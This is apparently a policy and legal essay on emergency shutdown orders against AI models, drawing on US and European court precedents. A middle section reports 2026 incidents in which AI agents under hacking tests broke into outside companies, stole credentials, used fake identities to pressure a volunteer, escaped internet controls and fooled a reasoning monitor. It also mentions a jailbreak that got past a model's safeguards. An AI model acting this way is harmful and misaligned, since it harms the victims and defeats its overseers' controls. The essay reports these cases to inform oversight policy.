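### Software and model answers as speech

These safeguards apply only if the government is restricting speech, and courts have only partly settled that question. The closest case is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish it, but the government required an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that the program's source code was expression and that the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials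 could delay some applications indefinitely and applicants could not seek court review. The Commerce Department ran that licensing system too, which makes the ruling attractive to anyone challenging a letter like Lutnick's. However, the ruling is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

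Other courts have agreed that source code can be speech but have given the government more power to restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court in New York treated a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The Supreme Court drew a related distinction in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), holding that permit rules for park events don't need the *Freedman* safeguards if they apply regardless of what people plan to say. The government would argue that an order against a model's hacking ability likewise isn't aimed at ideas.

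The law is less settled on whether a model's answers are speech than on whether source code is, since no person wrote the answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. Users' rights may be the better argument, because they don't depend on whether a model can express anything.

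The free-speech case for going to a judge first is strong if officials want to stop a chatbot from discussing an election, and fairly weak if they want to stop it from writing code that attacks a power station. A shutdown stops both kinds of answer, so a challenger could argue that it is too broad. Congress has also limited the use of emergency economic powers to restrict information.

### Britain's court orders

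Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can investigate and fine companies itself, but it needs a court's permission to cut off an online service. A *service restriction order* requires other businesses, such as payment processors and advertising companies, to stop working with the service. If that isn't enough, an *access restriction order* can require internet providers or app stores to block it.

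Before making a full order, the judge must be satisfied that the provider is breaking a duty under the Act, that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the country, and that it is proportionate to the risk. The provider will normally have defied an Ofcom decision already, but Ofcom can skip that stage if the danger justifies it.

The test for an interim order is easier to meet. Ofcom has to show only that a breach is likely and that the possible harm is too serious for it to wait until it can establish one. The interim order ends on a date the court sets, or earlier if the court decides on a full order first. Ofcom can apply without warning the provider if the judge accepts that this is appropriate. The interim test handles uncertainty better than Anthropic's imminence test because a very severe danger can justify acting on incomplete evidence.

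Ofcom has been slow to use these powers. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexualised images and described court orders of this kind as a step for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. It had not obtained one by then, more than two years after Parliament passed the Act, although the main duties had applied only since March 2025. Indonesia blocked Grok in the same month that Ofcom opened its investigation.

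The Act would also need changes before it could deal with dangerous models. It mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with one another, so many chatbots fall outside it. An order depends on a breach of duty, but a developer can release a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

### A dangerous model at two in the morning

Suppose government testers discover at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that a hosted model is helping attackers disable hospital networks, and the developer disagrees or doesn't answer the phone. A court-first rule looks weakest in this case, because the attacks would continue while officials looked for a judge.

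Supporters of asking a judge first can reply that courts already work at night. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a case about blood tests for drunk drivers, Chief Justice Roberts described a Kansas county where police email warrant requests to judges' iPads and judges have returned signed warrants in under 15 minutes. Injunctions can be quick too. On Saturday 28 January 2017, the day after President Trump signed an order barring travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries, lawyers for two detained Iraqis went to the federal court in Brooklyn. That night, Judge Ann Donnelly held a hearing and temporarily stopped deportations under the order nationwide.

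A judge can shut down computer systems this way. In February 2010 Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia to act against Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The judge ordered 277 internet domains cut off before the operators knew about the case.

These examples are encouraging, but they are easier than the hospital case. A judge signing a blood-test warrant answers a familiar question on a standard form, and Microsoft had prepared its case long before it filed. A judge woken to read about a jailbreak would have to rely heavily on a sworn statement from the government's testers. That could work under a test like Britain's interim one, but not if the judge had to decide every technical question without deference, as in Anthropic's draft.

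The earlier invented example gives a rough estimate of the cost of delay. A model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one does $20 billion of harm over two days. If the harm builds up evenly, waiting three hours for a judge has an expected cost of $125 million. Acting first and holding a hearing within two days has an expected cost of about $51 million from mistaken shutdowns, so even a judge who never made a mistake would not be worth waiting for. If a dangerous model would do only $1 billion of harm, the wait costs about $6 million. Assuming the judge never refuses a justified order, waiting is then worthwhile if the judge would catch more than about one in eight mistaken orders.

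This suggests a court-first rule with an exception for the worst cases, and American surveillance law already has such a rule. The government normally needs approval from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected foreign spy. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the wiretap at once, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for approval within seven days. If the court refuses, the wiretap must stop.

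An exception like that brings the strict position close to the middle one, but the two still place the burden on different parties. An emergency order under the aviation procedure stays in force unless the certificate holder objects, whereas the surveillance procedure requires the government to go to court even if nobody complains. That difference would have mattered in June, when the company with the best case against the order was negotiating with the government and did not sue.

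## How fast real AI incidents have moved

The argument for acting without a hearing assumes that officials learn of a danger while they can still stop it, and that the developer won't stop it first. Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and a British government institute disclosed eight incidents that test these assumptions. In each, an AI agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) took hostile action against real companies or people. All eight happened during evaluations of how well the models could hack.

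### Eight incidents

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, which times the attack to the minute, OpenAI's agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July and were copying its private code within two days. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, dates the last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct to the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face found and removed the intruder itself. On 16 July it announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), stating that it had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

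That news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its old test runs. It reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September. The UK's AI Security Institute described its own case in *Incident Report*. Much less is public about the Meta and Google cases. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran.

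The times below run from the first known hostile act against an outsider.

| Incident | Time to detection | Time to containment | Time until a government knew | Who contained it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face: within 5 days; OpenAI: 8 days | Last recorded action at Hugging Face after about 2½ days; OpenAI began stopping its agents after 8 days | Within 5 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Agents ran commands on 41 servers, took credentials and copied four private code collections |
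| Anthropic's Mythos 5, date not reported | Not reported (Anthropic found it on 24 July) | About 1 hour for the malicious software | Not reported | A public software library's automatic security system | The software ran on 15 systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, date not reported | Not reported (found on 24 July) | Not reported | Not reported | Apparently nobody | The model took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
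| Anthropic's internal research model, date not reported | Not reported (found on 24 July) | Not reported, but within a single test run | Not reported | The model stopped by itself | The model broke into one company's application |
| Early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, January | About 7 months | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The model broke into outside systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, 25 July | About 3 days | Within an hour of detection | About 3 days | The institute | The institute found no real-world harm |
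| Meta's Muse Spark, date not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The model broke into one company |
| Google's Gemini, May | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The model broke into three companies |

The earliest of Anthropic's first three cases dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), the model also altered the victim's systems, but an AI wrote that summary.

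### Whether an order could have come first

No order could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face once it had begun. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that the date of the report to the FBI is unknown. Even if the FBI heard on the first day, officials would not have known whom to send an order to, because Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted or an open-weight model, let alone whose it was. OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the hackers had reached OpenAI's data.

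Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still running, and on 19 July they broke into OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03, but staff did not begin stopping the agents until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets. A faster response by OpenAI would have prevented some of this, but a government could not have prevented it because nobody outside OpenAI knew about the break-in.

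An order on 21 July might have stopped all training and use of the main model responsible up to four days sooner. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before it went public that day, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). By then it had already blocked the test. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and it stopped all training and use of the main one on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. The gain from an order would have been modest, since nothing public suggests that the models attacked anyone during those four days.

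The better opportunity to intervene came before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd activity, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline, rebuilt it with some fixes, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began more than five days after the 5 July discovery. An official who knew on 5 July what OpenAI knew could have demanded an explanation, tested it, and even held a short hearing before anyone outside the company was harmed.

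So there was time for some procedure, but no official had the information, and it is far from certain that an official would have used the time well. OpenAI reported that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of what the agents were doing. The warning signs look much clearer now than they could have at the time. Representative Casar's office criticised OpenAI for letting its tests continue after both alerts, but a government reviewer who knew less about the system might have done the same.

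IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that what policymakers learn about the case depends on voluntary disclosure. Mandatory reporting would not automatically have fixed this. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours in cases of imminent danger. A 15-day deadline counted from 5 July would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The July warning might not have been reportable at all, because most of the law's categories also require death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

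The Kill Switch Act would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep forensic records, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026). In the OpenAI incident, these requirements might have helped more than the shutdown power. But the bill defines the systems it covers partly by revenue, and it is unclear whether that would include a research prototype that OpenAI never sold.

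In Anthropic's cases, an emergency order would have come far too late to stop the attacks. They were over by 23 July, when the company began its review and stopped all its hacking tests. The first two victims it contacted had not noticed anything. Officials could still have added an outside check by demanding records, without shutting down any system. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, which the company found only while gathering records for independent evaluators. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

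The British case needed no order, because a government body was running the test. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. Pinsent Masons says the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day. The institute's speed is encouraging, but the agents had been acting against real people for about three days before anyone noticed. In the worst episode, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

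The public record has too little detail to tell whether an order could have arrived in time in the Meta and Google cases. Google confirmed its incident months after it happened, so an order issued in response to the announcement would have come too late to stop it.

### Hours, days and weeks

Some harm happens within minutes or hours. The software that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour, during which 15 real systems ran it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), attackers stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, and their AI agents dealt with technical problems without a human operator. This supports the claim that AI can do damage faster than any hearing, but even an order without a hearing can come too late, since somebody must first notice the problem, tell an official and work out which company to contact.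 Even the June order, which involved almost no procedure, came three days after Fable 5's release.

At that speed, only automatic defences or the company's own staff can help. The library's security system removed the malicious software automatically. Anthropic has since tested monitors that can block an agent while it works, and found that they reliably catch behaviour like that in its incidents. A different type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Governments can require good automatic defences only in advance, and ordinary rulemaking is fast enough for that.

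Emergency orders are most useful against harm that continues for days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and after discovering its role, OpenAI needed five more days to stop the main model completely. The Fable 5 jailbreak would be another example if it was as dangerous as the government believed. An immediate order with a ruling on the emergency within five days, as in aviation, suits this kind of danger. So does an urgent application to a judge, which can take a few hours. Nothing in these incidents shows which is better or justifies leaving out both.

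Other problems lasted for weeks or months. OpenAI's agents first got around its internet controls on 26 May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face. In January, tests that Anthropic thought were offline had a live internet connection, which the company did not discover until July. Six of the eight incidents took place in tests that Irregular built or ran, so a regulator that had learned of one could have told all of Irregular's customers to check their own tests. Under ordinary safety regulation, an inspector could have given the companies notice, heard their objections and still required a fix before the summer.

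Officials have used slow methods since July. Two leaders of a House cybersecurity panel, one from each party, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). A group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company on 4 August. These letters could not have stopped an attack, but OpenAI had already shut the models down, and the officials mainly needed to find out what had gone wrong.

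### What the June shutdown cost

The benefit of a fast order has to be weighed against the harm of a mistaken one, and the only large example is the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The harm from that shutdown is hard to quantify. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. If all of them lost access for the 14 days before Lutnick's first exemptions, they lost at least 2,100 organisation-days in total. Some waited longer, because Lutnick's first list included only a little over 100 institutions. Fable 5's ordinary customers lost access for about 18 days, but there seems to be no public count of those customers or of the money they lost.

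No one has published how many software flaws went unrepaired, either. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She thought they had limited time to do this before attackers learned to make full use of such models, and that the order had shortened that time. The executives who wrote to Lutnick in June complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". They had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but they could still be right.

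Hugging Face's experience in July gives a better idea of what defenders lose. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. A company under attack could lose those days if its model disappeared. But Hugging Face had first tried hosted models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, which no order to an American developer could have turned off. Losing Fable 5 would therefore have made little difference to this kind of work, though losing Mythos 5, which had lighter safeguards, probably hurt its users more.

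Among allied governments, Britain had the clearest loss, because its AI Security Institute had to break off testing in June. Nobody seems to have measured that loss either, but the institute's July test suggests what it could have missed. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions recorded in that test. If Lutnick had kept the model from foreigners all summer, a volunteer programmer would have been spared a nasty experience, but the institute would probably not have learned that the model would deceive real people to finish a task.

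Companies might also become less willing to cooperate, which would be serious because governments depend heavily on them to report incidents. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why developers would help with government testing if it could lead to such aggressive action. There is little sign so far that companies are cooperating less. Anthropic published its first three cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement, even though two of the victims had noticed nothing and the third might never have known.

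Without a figure for lost business or unrepaired flaws, it is impossible to say whether the June order cost more than it prevented.

### What eight incidents can't show

These cases are a poor sample of what might go wrong. They all come from tests, usually with some safeguards switched off. None killed anyone, and none involved an open-weight model that strangers had downloaded. An attack on a hospital or a power grid might leave much less time between the first warning and irreversible harm. Six of the eight cases also involved the same testing company, so together they provide less evidence than eight unrelated accidents would.

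The sample also depends on what companies chose to look for and disclose. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI about reports that its agents had hijacked a German website and that the company had known by June but had not disclosed it. If the reports are right, at least one earlier incident is missing from the table, and there may be others that no developer has found.

Most importantly, none of these developers is known to have recognised an attack in progress and refused to stop it. OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June, apparently because they misjudged it. An order would be most valuable against a company that understood the danger and kept its model running anyway, perhaps because it was losing a race with a competitor. The nearest example is the refusal David Sacks alleges over the Fable 5 jailbreak, which Anthropic has not confirmed. A developer that refused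 would have good reason to keep quiet, so its case is among the least likely to appear in a record built from companies' own reports.

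## Whether the reasons for an order can be published

A government that orders an AI model offline may have evidence that it can't safely show to the developer, let alone to the public. Sanctions officials have faced the same problem for more than twenty years. People they have sanctioned have sued often enough that European and American courts have worked out much of what officials must disclose, to whom and when.

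### How a designation works

Officials first build a file on a person or company from press reports, bank records and intelligence. If they decide the evidence meets a legal test, such as support for a terrorist group, they add the name to a public list, a step called *designation*. Banks must then freeze the target's money, and most businesses must stop dealing with the target. Officials give no warning, because the target could move the money within minutes. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of these lists, largely under IEEPA. In the European Union, the Council, where ministers from the member governments meet, decides whom to list, and some EU lists copy one kept by the United Nations.

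Like an emergency order against a model, an asset freeze takes effect at once, is meant to prevent harm, and can ruin the target before any court rules. But thousands of banks have to obey a freeze, so officials must publish the target's name and the legal basis from the start, and the dispute in sanctions cases has been about the reasons. Lutnick could send his June letter privately because only one company had to obey it.

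### The European cases

In 2002 the Council of the EU froze the funds of the Organisation des Modjahedines du peuple d'Iran (OMPI), an exiled Iranian opposition group, without telling it why. The court now called the General Court annulled that decision in *OMPI v Council* (2006). The judges accepted that a first freeze has to come as a surprise, but held that the Council must give its reasons with the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards. To keep the freeze in place, it must give its reasons in advance. Without them, the group can't defend itself and a court can't review the decision.

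The Council then sent OMPI its reasons but kept it on the list. OMPI won twice more in court in 2008, the second time partly because France would not let even the judges see evidence that France had supplied. The Council removed OMPI from the list in January 2009.

The UN listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden on 17 October 2001, and the EU copied the listing two days later. The authorities had still not disclosed the evidence or their reasons to him when the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided *Kadi I* in 2008, according to Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013). The court held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. It annulled the EU listing but left it in force for up to three months so that the Council could correct the procedure.

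Kadi received a summary of the UN's reasons seven years after the first listing. The European Commission gave him 19 days to comment and then listed him again. He sued again, and the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the final judgment in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), usually called *Kadi II*. The judges examined each of the five reasons in the summary. One was that companies he owned in Albania had passed money to extremists, which the judges found too vague because it named no company, date or extremist. The other four were specific enough to answer, but nobody produced evidence for three of them, including a claim that people may have planned an attack at a Bosnian bank in which Kadi held shares. The last concerned a man whom Kadi had hired in 1992. The court thought this might have justified a listing in 2002 but was too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

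Kadi won, though the UN had already removed him from its own list the year before.

Officials now disclose more of their reasons for sanctions. Since 2008, a country that proposes a name for the UN sanctions list has had to mark which parts of its case the UN may publish, and the UN committee has posted a summary of its reasons for each name. The EU prints a short statement of reasons beside each name in its official journal. Marking the publishable parts while drafting would suit AI orders, because the official who writes a sentence knows whether it came from a secret or a public source.

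Lutnick's letter apparently named no user, event or capability, so it would probably have failed for the same reason as the claim about the Albanian companies. The court's treatment of the old evidence is more helpful to governments, because it suggests that fairly thin reasons can support an order in its first days if they are specific, and that officials need better ones to renew it.

### The American cases

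American judges have reached a similar rule through the constitutional guarantee of due process, but they give classified evidence more protection.

In February 2006 OFAC froze the assets of KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, while it investigated whether the charity was funding Hamas. In *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009), Judge James Carr held that OFAC had violated due process by failing to tell the charity promptly and clearly what it was accused of. The following year he ordered the government to declassify or summarise the secret evidence. If the government could do neither, it had to let the charity's lawyers obtain security clearances and read the evidence. The parties settled in 2011, and OFAC never completed the designation.

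In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2011, amended 2012), a federal appeals court in California found that OFAC had told the Oregon branch of a Saudi charity only one of its three reasons for designating it. The court also found that OFAC should have offered an unclassified summary of the secret evidence or let a lawyer with security clearance see it. But the court upheld the designation because it was confident that correcting these failures would not have changed the result. This weakens the rule considerably, because officials have less reason to write a summary if a court may later decide, partly from evidence the charity has never seen, that the summary would have made no difference.

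In the most useful American case for AI companies, Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. One project was inside restricted Navy training airspace, and the others were within seven miles of it. In July the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, ordered Ralls to stop building. In September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects. Neither CFIUS nor the President disclosed the evidence behind their orders.

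In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, Judge Henderson (2014) held that officials must notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not require them to disclose classified evidence. Ralls had already answered questions and given the committee a presentation, but this was not enough because it did not know which concerns it had to answer. Ralls might have had a good reply, since the government admitted in court that there were other foreign-owned turbines near the same airspace. Anthropic similarly found that other models on sale could do what Fable 5 had done.

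On 21 November 2014 CFIUS gave Ralls 3,487 unclassified pages, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Many of them may have been routine, but Ralls had seen none of the government's evidence before it sued. The trial judge also required a log of anything officials withheld as privileged, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The two sides later settled, and Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* attributes this to their wish to keep what each had won.

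Two other parts of Henderson's opinion would help an AI developer. First, she decided whether the procedure was fair even though the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's findings. A company could argue that the same should apply under ECRA, which rules out most ordinary court review. Second, she rejected the government's argument that Ralls had no protected property because it had bought the projects knowing that the president might block the purchase. She noted that valid contracts count as property. A developer with paying customers could use that point against the claim that nobody has a right to export.

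*Ralls* doesn't settle how long officials may wait to give reasons after an emergency shutdown. Henderson required disclosure before the president's final order, but left the challenge to the July order and its August replacement for the trial judge to decide.

### How well the devices for secret evidence work

Judges have tried several ways of using evidence that the affected party can't see. The simplest is an unclassified summary, which works when it contains facts that the other side can check. Kadi answered the claim about the Bosnian bank with auditors' reports, and pointed out that the Saudi authorities had never questioned him about it. An AI developer is better placed than most people to use a summary. If officials say that a certain kind of request gets past a model's safeguards, the developer can test it the same day. But the government writes the summary and may leave out facts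 that weaken its case.

A security-cleared lawyer can look for those facts. Britain uses *special advocates*, cleared lawyers who read the secret evidence and argue for the affected person. After reading it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person, so they can't ask for an innocent explanation. In an AI case, a lawyer who reads that a suspicious customer ran thousands of queries may not know that this is normal for a software company. The lawyer would need help from a cleared engineer. Clearances often take months, and the June order lasted 18 days, so the government would have to clear a few people at each large developer before any emergency. Some developers that work with the Pentagon probably already have cleared staff.

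The judge can also read the evidence alone, which is quick because American federal judges don't need a clearance. In *Kadi II*, the Court of Justice tried to make up for the affected party's absence:

- The authority, not the listed person, has to prove its case.
- The judge decides whether the evidence really needs to stay secret. If it doesn't and the authority still won't disclose it, the judge ignores it.
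- If the secrecy is justified, the judge considers alternatives such as a summary, and decides whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person couldn't answer it.

European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) notes that the court stated no role for the listed person in deciding whether the secrecy is justified. It also says the court ruled, "not uncontroversially", that security can never justify withholding evidence from the judges.

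A government that copied these rules unchanged could have reliable proof and still lose in court. An ally may supply the evidence but forbid anyone to pass it on, as France did with the EU's judges. If a British regulator shut down a model because of an American tip, it might have to let a dangerous system back online because the United States wouldn't share the source. But if secret evidence counts in full, as it can in American courts, officials have little reason to declassify anything. Courts could compromise by giving secret evidence full weight in the first week and less when officials ask to renew the order.

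### Two technology bans with public reasons

In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The department published its determination in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, including the legal basis and the products covered. Kaspersky had to stop new sales by 20 July and software updates by 29 September. The department reasoned that Russia could use the software to steal files, install malicious code or hold back updates, because it can compel companies under its jurisdiction to cooperate and antivirus software has deep access to a computer. The department had shown Kaspersky its provisional findings, and it explained why the company's proposed safeguards were not enough. Two years later, the same department sent Anthropic a private letter that apparently contained no facts.

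TikTok's case is a better test because the government did have secret evidence and tried to use it. In 2020, judges blocked President Trump's attempt to restrict the app under IEEPA, so Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring its Chinese parent company to sell it or lose access to the American market. When TikTok sued, the government filed classified material and gave the company a redacted copy. TikTok's lawyers objected. According to the legal site Lawfare, they proposed as an alternative that the court appoint a *special master*, a neutral person who could reduce the unfairness of using evidence the company couldn't fully see.

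The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, let the government file the classified material but upheld the law "based upon the public record". The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for the government without using the classified evidence in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Justice Gorsuch, writing only for himself, was pleased that the Court had not used it, because secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns". He thought there might be a fair way to handle such evidence and suggested that Congress consider the question. The Court did not say that using the evidence would have been wrong.

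The public evidence was enough partly because the justices gave the government's predictions "substantial respect". The government had to show that China might use TikTok to collect Americans' data, not that China had done so. Supporters of fast orders often rely on such deference to argue against review, but it also makes publishing reasons easier, because a government that doesn't have to prove every point can keep more of its secrets.

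These cases don't show that officials can write good reasons within hours. Executive branch officials negotiated with TikTok for two years before Congress acted, and Kaspersky had months to respond. Both dangers also came from foreign control of a company. Officials can describe that kind of danger in detail without helping an attacker, but they can't do the same for a jailbreak. Still, the president must give public notice and send Congress a public report before applying the 2024 law to another company's app.

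### The secret protocol for mobile networks

The strongest precedent for secrecy is *EPIC v. DHS* (2015). The Department of Homeland Security has a protocol, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the protocol under the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC also wanted the list of questions that officials use to decide whether a shutdown is necessary, according to a court filing (Department of Homeland Security, 2013).

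The department released a heavily redacted copy. It argued that criminals could use the full text to impersonate officials and get round the checks that confirm an order is real, according to midpage's case summary (2015). The trial judge ruled for EPIC, but the D.C. Circuit reversed. The Act exempts law enforcement records if their release could reasonably endanger "any individual", and the court held that the department didn't have to identify who that might be. The court thought the exemption covered much, if not all, of the protocol (Justia, *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS*, 2015).

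The worry about impersonation applies to AI as well. If a developer switches off its model whenever an official-looking letter arrives, a forger could cut off a hospital or a competitor's customers. The government should therefore keep the contact names, codes and call-back steps secret. But EPIC asked for a standing procedure, not the reasons for a particular shutdown, and it relied on a public records statute, whereas Ralls relied on a constitutional right to answer the case against it. So the decision in EPIC's case gives officials little support for hiding their reasons from a company whose product they have shut down.

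Keeping the list of questions secret is harder to defend, because without it developers can't tell what to avoid and the public can't tell whether officials followed it. Someone who knew the questions might stage a false incident to get a rival's model shut down, but government testers should catch most attempts. The White House has likewise not published its framework for reviewing new AI models.

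### What an AI order could disclose

Officials can often tell the developer more than they tell the public, so the two need separate deadlines.

| Part of the order | To the developer | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | At once | At once |
| Scope: which models, users and uses | At once | At once |
| Duration, and what would end the order | At once | At once, leaving out details that would reveal the flaw |
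| Finding: what the danger is, who tested it and when | At once | A few sentences at once, and a fuller statement within days |
| Technical detail, such as a working jailbreak | At once, if the developer needs it to fix the problem | After a fix, or never if no fix is possible |
| Intelligence sources and verification codes | A summary of the intelligence, or access for cleared staff; only the codes it needs | Never, or after declassification |

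The first three rows should cause little trouble. India's Supreme Court already requires officials to publish orders that shut down the internet, which can be just as urgent. When officials suspend a whole model, its users notice within minutes, so there is no point in hiding that the order exists. But announcing an order against a single account could warn a suspect, so a judge could approve a short delay in publishing it.

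Publishing the finding needs more care, but the June order suggests that a short version is usually safe. Anthropic described the jailbreak in general terms on the evening it received the letter, and David Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day. There is no public evidence that this helped an attacker, and the models were already off by then. The legal basis was the least dangerous part to publish, but it took four days to come out.

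Lutnick could have published a usable order that Friday in five or six sentences. It would have cited the two legal provisions, named the models and set an end date. It would also have said that an outside company had got past Fable 5's safeguards, whether the government's own testers had confirmed this, and what Anthropic had to fix. He could have left out any suspicion about a China-linked group.

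Just Security suggested that the department publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. The guidance on other models should wait until their developers have had time to act, because naming models that are still running would tell attackers which ones to target. Similarly, software researchers commonly tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish the details once there is a fix.

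For open-weight models, it may never be safe to publish the technical detail, because a method for getting dangerous help will keep working on copies people have already downloaded. Officials could still publish the rest of the order and let a judge or an expert with security clearance check the method in private.

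## Whether expiry dates end emergencies

Lutnick's June letter applied "until further notice", but an expiry date would not necessarily have ended it. The United States has put expiry dates on national emergencies for almost fifty years, but very few have ended because they reached those dates.

### How a national emergency starts and stops

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control business with wartime enemies, and in the 1930s it let presidents use the same powers in peacetime. In the 1970s congressional committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service study by Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024, updated September 2025). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which sets the procedure for declaring, renewing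 and ending an emergency, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which supplies the economic powers.

To use IEEPA, a president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president publishes the declaration, names the laws the government will use, and reports to Congress at the start and every six months. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it in the preceding 90 days. The president can renew it any number of times without new evidence. Each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency, but nothing happens if it doesn't.

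At first Congress could end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign. The Supreme Court made that impossible in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the country. The House of Representatives voted on its own to reverse the decision, as the immigration law allowed. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only if both houses pass a measure and present it to the president, and concurrent resolutions are not presented to the president.

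In 1985 Congress therefore replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency against the president's wishes. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

### The record since 1979

By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in force. By September 2025 they had declared eight more, and only one had ended in those twenty months, which left 46 of 77 in force. Casey and colleagues found that these emergencies often last nearly a decade.

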